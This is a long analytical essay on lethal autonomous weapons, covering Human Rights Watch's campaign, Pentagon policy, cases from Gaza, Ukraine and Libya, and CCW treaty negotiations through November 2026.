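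In June 2026, a Senate committee tried to make the standard more concrete in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators can supervise a weapon and stop it. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central file of failures and near misses. The committee plainly did not see these safeguards as a step towards a ban, since the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee did accept one flat prohibition on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

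Those records would help more than further legal argument. The question will remain open until an autonomous weapon kills civilians unexpectedly and investigators try to trace the decision. HRW will have been right about the accountability gap if the inquiry finds that everyone involved did their job properly, but the gap will be smaller than it feared if investigators can show what the commander knew and a court can convict someone for recklessness.

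### Defining and inspecting the weapon

Anderson and Waxman called an absolute ban "unrealistic", partly because autonomy arrives in small steps, with no obvious point at which an ordinary weapon becomes a forbidden one. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, also advised against a global ban in its 2021 final report. It doubted that anyone could verify compliance and expected Russia and China to break their promises.

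The Pentagon's own definitions show how hard it is to separate autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if the weapon engages only targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Just Security applies this definition to a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is no longer clear that a person selected those targets, although the drones and the order have not changed.

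An inspector also cannot always tell from examining a weapon whether a human decides when it attacks. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. By that account, the drones are semi-autonomous because their makers and users have chosen to run them that way. During a war, an army could presumably choose to let them attack without an operator's decision, and they would look the same from outside.

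Human Rights Watch argued in 2014 that a ban would be easier to enforce than a set of restrictions. Monitors would know that any use was illegal and would not have to argue over questions such as whether a village counted as a populated area. This is a good argument for banning landmines, which anyone can recognise once they are out of the ground, but it works less well for a weapon whose legality depends on a software setting. HRW has since given up much of this advantage by proposing a treaty that would leave many autonomous weapons legal under limits on place, time and target. Monitors would then face the same disputes HRW warned about.

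The critics' objection about definition is weaker than they suggest. The Pentagon has used its definition since 2012 to decide which weapons need senior approval, which it could hardly do if the category were meaningless. Verification is a more serious obstacle, because foreign inspectors could not examine the software and orders for American weapons, as Pentagon officials can.

Governments could run a trial to find out how serious the verification problem is. They could let some of the drones in an exercise pick their own targets, then give inspectors the whole set and see whether the inspectors could identify those drones from logs that an army would be willing to show. If the inspectors could not, a treaty would have to rely mainly on stigma and on evidence from the battlefield, as the mine ban largely does.

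### Acting before the weapon is common

Anderson and Waxman thought a ban was premature. Research on machine decisions was only a few decades old, and they did not want to rule out technology that "might reduce risks to civilians". They preferred to let shared expectations, binding or not, grow gradually out of existing law and military practice. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in 2023, is close to what they had in mind. More than 50 states have endorsed its non-binding commitments on matters such as testing, training and human responsibility.

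HRW replied that governments rarely give up a weapon after paying for it, especially when their rivals have it. It borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. HRW counted only the expense of negotiating and implementing a treaty, which is small. But if Arkin is right, a treaty would also harm civilians whom better weapons would have spared. The principle cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which consequences of a treaty to count.

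HRW's best example of acting early is still the ban on blinding lasers. States adopted the protocol in October 1995, before armies had begun to deploy the weapons. In November 2015, HRW and the clinic published a report devoted to the ban, *Precedent for Preemption*, which appears in HRW's *Reviewing the Record* (2019).

Disgust seems to have contributed a great deal to the ban on blinding lasers. The Red Cross held meetings of experts on battlefield lasers between 1989 and 1991. One participant said he could never introduce such a weapon in his country "because public opinion would be repulsed at the idea". Human Rights Watch noted that the experts had not agreed that blinding lasers broke the core rules of the laws of war, but thought this shared revulsion was decisive. The precedent is encouraging for the campaign against killer robots, whose own legal forecasts are in dispute.

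The ban on blinding lasers also took little away from armies. It covered lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not those that measure distances and guide bombs. Giving up autonomy in targeting would affect drones, missiles, submarines and much else, and armies want it for reasons unrelated to cruelty. A blinding laser also leaves a distinctive injury, whereas a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone. The laser protocol bans only use and transfer, while in 2014 HRW wanted to ban development and production as well, which is far harder to check. The laser ban shows that states can act before a weapon spreads, but it is weak evidence that they will do so when the weapon is this useful.

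In any case, less time is left to act early. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, which fell in early September. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor and correct them as needed. HRW's standard would also require a person to understand and decide on each use of force.

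Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, opposed the Pentagon's revision of its autonomous weapons policy on military grounds. He wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of rushing it. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned of friendly fire and of enemies tricking hastily fielded weapons into causing incidents, which could lead to the United States losing its bases abroad. A general could share these concerns without having any interest in a treaty.

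In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Much of its equipment will presumably be drones with human pilots, but the command will still give unmanned warfare a four-star commander with a budget to defend. HRW said this kind of commitment would make a late ban difficult.

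The new directive will be a fair test of the gradual approach, though it cannot show what an earlier treaty would have done. If the Pentagon keeps the senior review and the requirement of human judgment while under orders to move faster, that will be some evidence for Anderson and Waxman's view that informal standards hold. If it drops them, that will support HRW's claim that non-binding rules give way under pressure.

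### Cases from Gaza, Ukraine and Libya

Recent wars have supplied some of the field evidence that HRW lacked in 2012, though much of it concerns weapons that a person still controls. In September 2024 HRW examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza. One, Lavender, scored residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and another, the Gospel, produced lists of buildings to attack. HRW warned that the tools appeared to rely on faulty data and rough approximations and could contribute to unlawful strikes. Gaza bears on the argument about responsibility, although it is not a test of autonomous weapons because people still ordered the attacks. An officer who approves a long list of names without time to check them is legally answerable for the strikes but may not be exercising much judgment.

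HRW's own findings on drones flown by people lend some support to Arkin's argument. In June 2025 it reported that Russian forces had repeatedly used small drones to attack civilians in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The operators could see their victims on live video and had as much control over each strike as HRW could ask for, yet compassion did not stop them. Still, Kherson does not show that machines would have done better. Arkin's robots would spare civilians because someone had programmed them to obey the law, and an army that targets civilians would not program them that way.

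Weapons that may attack without human control are rarer, and the evidence about them is weaker. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. The case supports the critics on verification, since even UN investigators could not establish what the drones had done. It does not support them on accountability, because nobody can assign blame for an attack before establishing whether a person chose the target.

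In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Just Security reports that operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but that the drones could keep flying after losing the signal, pick out targets within the group and detonate by themselves. The drones would probably count as semi-autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definitions, but they might not comply with a treaty that required a person to make a meaningful decision about each attack. The targets were aircraft on military airfields, where the risk to civilians is fairly low, so the operation also illustrates Schmitt's point about lawful uses.

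Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, comes closest to the weapon HRW predicted. It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming has cut off radio contact. The reports describe its capabilities but give no error rate, so neither side can use them as evidence on whether such weapons can comply with the laws of war. They do weaken HRW's 2014 argument that armies did not need full autonomy to protect their soldiers because remotely piloted drones already kept them out of danger. Jamming cuts the radio link those drones need, which gives both armies in Ukraine a reason to use drones that select targets without an operator.

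## Treaty talks since 2013, inside and outside the consensus forum

Governments that want to keep the talks in the CCW note that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it. A treaty that none of them joined would not bind the armies most likely to field autonomous weapons. HRW worked through the CCW for eight years but changed course after a conference there failed to agree on negotiations in December 2021. Since then it has argued that consensus gives those powers a veto, so willing states should negotiate elsewhere and let the others join later. The talks since 2013 largely support HRW's argument about the veto, but it is less clear how much a treaty made elsewhere would restrain the armies of states that stayed out.

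### From a UN rapporteur to a failed conference

Human rights officials took up the subject before disarmament diplomats did. In April 2013, the month of the campaign's launch, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, published a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" for the Human Rights Council. He urged states to declare moratoria on testing, producing and using such weapons until they had agreed on an international framework. HRW wanted a permanent ban, but the report put its concerns on a UN agenda.

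The Council does not write weapons treaties. In November 2013, only a year after HRW's first report, the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss the weapons, and they held informal meetings in the spring of 2014, 2015 and 2016. HRW timed *Shaking the Foundations* to appear just before the 2014 meeting and *Mind the Gap* just before the 2015 one. Delegates could discuss the reports' arguments but had no mandate to negotiate.

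The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which the parties set up in December 2016, was more formal but had no mandate to write a treaty either. Its first session was cancelled because states had not paid their dues, and it first met in November 2017. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the parties negotiate a binding instrument, but could not get consensus. In 2019, the parties agreed on 11 guiding principles, among them that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles do not appear to have led any army to give up a weapon.

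HRW and the Harvard clinic published *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* in December 2021, shortly before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. They argued that existing law was inadequate and that states should turn to another forum if the conference did not agree to negotiate. The conference agreed to ten more days of expert talks in 2022.

### Looking for another forum

In *An Agenda for Action* (November 2022), HRW and the clinic set out two alternatives. Willing states could hold their own talks, as they had on landmines and cluster munitions, or work through the UN General Assembly, as they had on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Either way, negotiators could settle disputes by voting. The General Assembly would also include more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW. The opponents would take part too, but they could not block a text alone. Talks among willing states would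 probably move faster, but some government would have to convene them.

Regional meetings helped build support for a treaty. At a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding instrument, and Caribbean and West African governments later issued their own declarations. In April 2024, HRW and 144 states took part in a conference that Austria hosted in Vienna. It produced a chair's summary but no date for negotiations. Austria has come closest to the role Canada and Norway played in the earlier campaigns, but it has not yet invited other governments to draft a treaty.

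The Human Rights Council returned to the subject in October 2022, when it asked its advisory committee to study the human rights implications of new military technology. The request suited HRW's arguments about policing and dignity, though the Council, as in 2013, could not write a weapons treaty. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement.

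The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025. The First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament before the Assembly does, approved a further resolution in November 2025 by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the earlier resolutions, voted against this one.

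On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A majority of that size could open treaty talks in the Assembly, but it has used its votes to press the CCW to act, which suggests that many of these governments still want the military powers to take part.

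### What the experts agreed in September 2026

From 2024 the Netherlands chaired the expert group and revised a draft, called the rolling text, from session to session. The parties had told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. In early September 2026 the group adopted a final version by consensus.

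That version affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. The United States and Russia had accepted both points. But Human Rights Watch reported that they and other governments had insisted on cutting widely supported provisions. The group removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law.

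The narrower scope leaves out policing, which HRW wants a treaty to cover. Dropping the four technical terms may matter more in war, because HRW's idea of meaningful control includes predictability and reliability. A government could accept the September text and still deploy a weapon whose behaviour its operators could not explain.

After years of trying, the experts also agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with resulting loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the agreement settles less than it seems to. Earlier drafts counted only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The final wording requires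 only that they operate together, so it could include sensors and software in a network whose parts change from one attack to the next. The group's chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

The word "capable" also widens the description. A drone with an autonomous mode would presumably fall under it even if its operators always approved the target. Inspectors would then not have to establish which mode an army had used, but the description would also cover many weapons that armies regard as ordinary. A treaty would have to specify separately what operators may do with them.

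### The November conference

Negotiators had three proposals to consider before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

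The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a working paper of 4 November in which the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly, and that such rules would avoid creating one legal regime for countries that ratified a treaty and another for everyone else. The point about speed is reasonable for technical standards, but five years is a long time to spend on rules whose main advantage is quick adoption.

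Russia first objected to the observers. In the week before the conference, it had stalled two other CCW meetings by demanding that observer organisations speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". The demand was aimed mainly at the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), the United States also objected to Russia's conditions. On the opening Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. Delegates met informally instead, but observers, including civil society groups as well as the EU, were shut out.

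*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Løvold works with Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and part of his account concerns closed meetings. According to him, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that meant. Overnight the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

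At about two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will resume work in 2027 and report in 2028. Adopting the result as a binding protocol will again require consensus.

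Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, relays Politico's report that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, as well as Russia, resisted binding rules. France wanted a hybrid document, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Brazil, Ireland and other supporters of a treaty compromised in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Consensus favours governments that are content with no agreement, since they can wait while the others make concessions.

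Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could also be seen as falling short. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the Red Cross expressed regret. Before the conference, the campaign had called a mandate with no specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", which implies that its allies should have refused this deal.

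### Why HRW went back to the CCW

HRW had given up on the CCW in 2021, but in September 2026 it asked the parties to open negotiations there. It called the experts' text a sufficient foundation, even after the cuts, and said the support for talks was the strongest momentum yet for a CCW treaty. HRW's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before the conference, warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

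The request was less of a reversal than it appears, because HRW had objected to waiting indefinitely for consensus, and a mandate with a deadline would have limited the wait. A protocol that the United States and Russia had helped write would also have been worth more than one they ignored. If the conference failed, governments reluctant to leave the CCW would have one more reason to do so. The Norwegian Red Cross was already urging Norway to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

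The actual result gives HRW a weaker case for moving the talks out of the CCW than an open failure would have. Governments that prefer to stay in the CCW can say that it is producing an instrument and that outside talks should wait until 2028. They may well be sincere, but the same reasoning has kept the talks there since 2013.

### How many states support a treaty

Campaigners and reporters cite several totals, which measure different commitments:

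| Date | States | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 | Called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| August 2020 | 97 | Had stated any position, for or against, in HRW's *Stopping Killer Robots* |
| September 2026 | 76 | Supported negotiations based on the expert group's text |
| September 2026 | 130 | Had expressed general support for a binding instrument since monitoring began |
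| October 2026 | 163 | Voted in the First Committee for the CCW to advance to negotiations |
| November 2026 | 98 | Supported a binding protocol, or were open to one, midway through the conference |

A state can vote for negotiations on "an instrument" without endorsing a binding one, let alone a ban, so the rise from 28 to 163 does not mean that support grew sixfold. At least 87 of the governments that voted yes in October had not joined the 76 that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text.

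The total of 76 is the most informative for the CCW, because it concerns a specific draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives the tally kept by the campaign's monitoring project. The tally started from 46 states at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, many through a statement by the African Group, and four more in September. Some of these states have not explicitly asked for a binding treaty. They also endorsed versions of the text that predate the last week of cuts, so they may not all be as satisfied with the final version as HRW was.

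The November total of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The drop from 130 doesn't show that any state changed sides, because the larger total includes statements made over many years and in other forums.

Opposition is also stronger among the countries that speak most in the negotiations than in the overall totals. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position.

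### Landmines and cluster munitions as models

HRW's case for leaving the CCW rests largely on two precedents. In May 1996, CCW parties agreed only to weak limits on landmines. That October, Canada invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban, and 122 of them did. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. Under a consensus rule, it could have held out for the exceptions or blocked the treaty. The treaty on cluster munitions came about in a similar way. In November 2006, a CCW conference refused to negotiate a ban. Norway then started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

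In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have allowed armies to keep many cluster munitions. About 50 states blocked it because they thought it would undercut the stronger ban they had just made. Supporters of a killer robots treaty could use the same veto in 2028 against a CCW instrument with weak rules.

Britain and Japan joined both the mine and cluster munition treaties, but in November 2026 both reportedly resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. A killer robots treaty might have to begin without the important American allies that supported the two earlier treaties, HRW's precedents, from the start. That would make it harder to stigmatise the weapons among the most important armies.

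Even the older treaties have lost members. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty. All five states that were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty had left by February 2026. The United States, which belongs to neither treaty, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Both treaties still work, with more than 100 members each. But a government that fears invasion, as those five did, will want autonomous drones at least as much as mines.

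### How far the campaign has succeeded

HRW and its partners were most successful at setting the agenda. The CCW took up their subject a year after *Losing Humanity*, and few weapons have reached formal talks so early. Their vocabulary has also spread. "Killer robots" now appears in news headlines, such as Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), and the September text's phrase "human control and judgment" combines "control", the campaigners' preferred word, with "judgment", the Pentagon's.

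It is harder to say how much the campaign influenced governments. Support grew during its lobbying, but this period also included appeals from the Red Cross and Guterres, years of Austrian diplomacy, and the war in Ukraine. The campaign still has no treaty, whereas the International Campaign to Ban Landmines had one five years after its founding in 1992.

In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots*, first published in 2020, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines. They concluded that it was unlikely to succeed because it followed those campaigns too closely. Landmines are particular objects with visible victims, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and armies value it far more than they valued blinding lasers. In an earlier article, Rosert and Sauer had urged campaigners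 to rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which might not hold as technology improves, and more on human dignity.

HRW's current treaty proposal includes a general duty of human control and appeals to dignity, which addresses much of the criticism of how the campaign defined autonomous weapons and argued against them. The proposal does little to address the weapons' military value, which jamming in Ukraine has increased since Rosert and Sauer wrote.

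The campaign may now also have victims to cite. Løvold points to reports from August 2026 of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. If investigators can establish that the weapons chose those targets themselves, HRW will be able to take survivors' testimony to the negotiators. There is a precedent for banning weapons that armies find useful, since 107 states agreed to ban cluster munitions, which were useful too.
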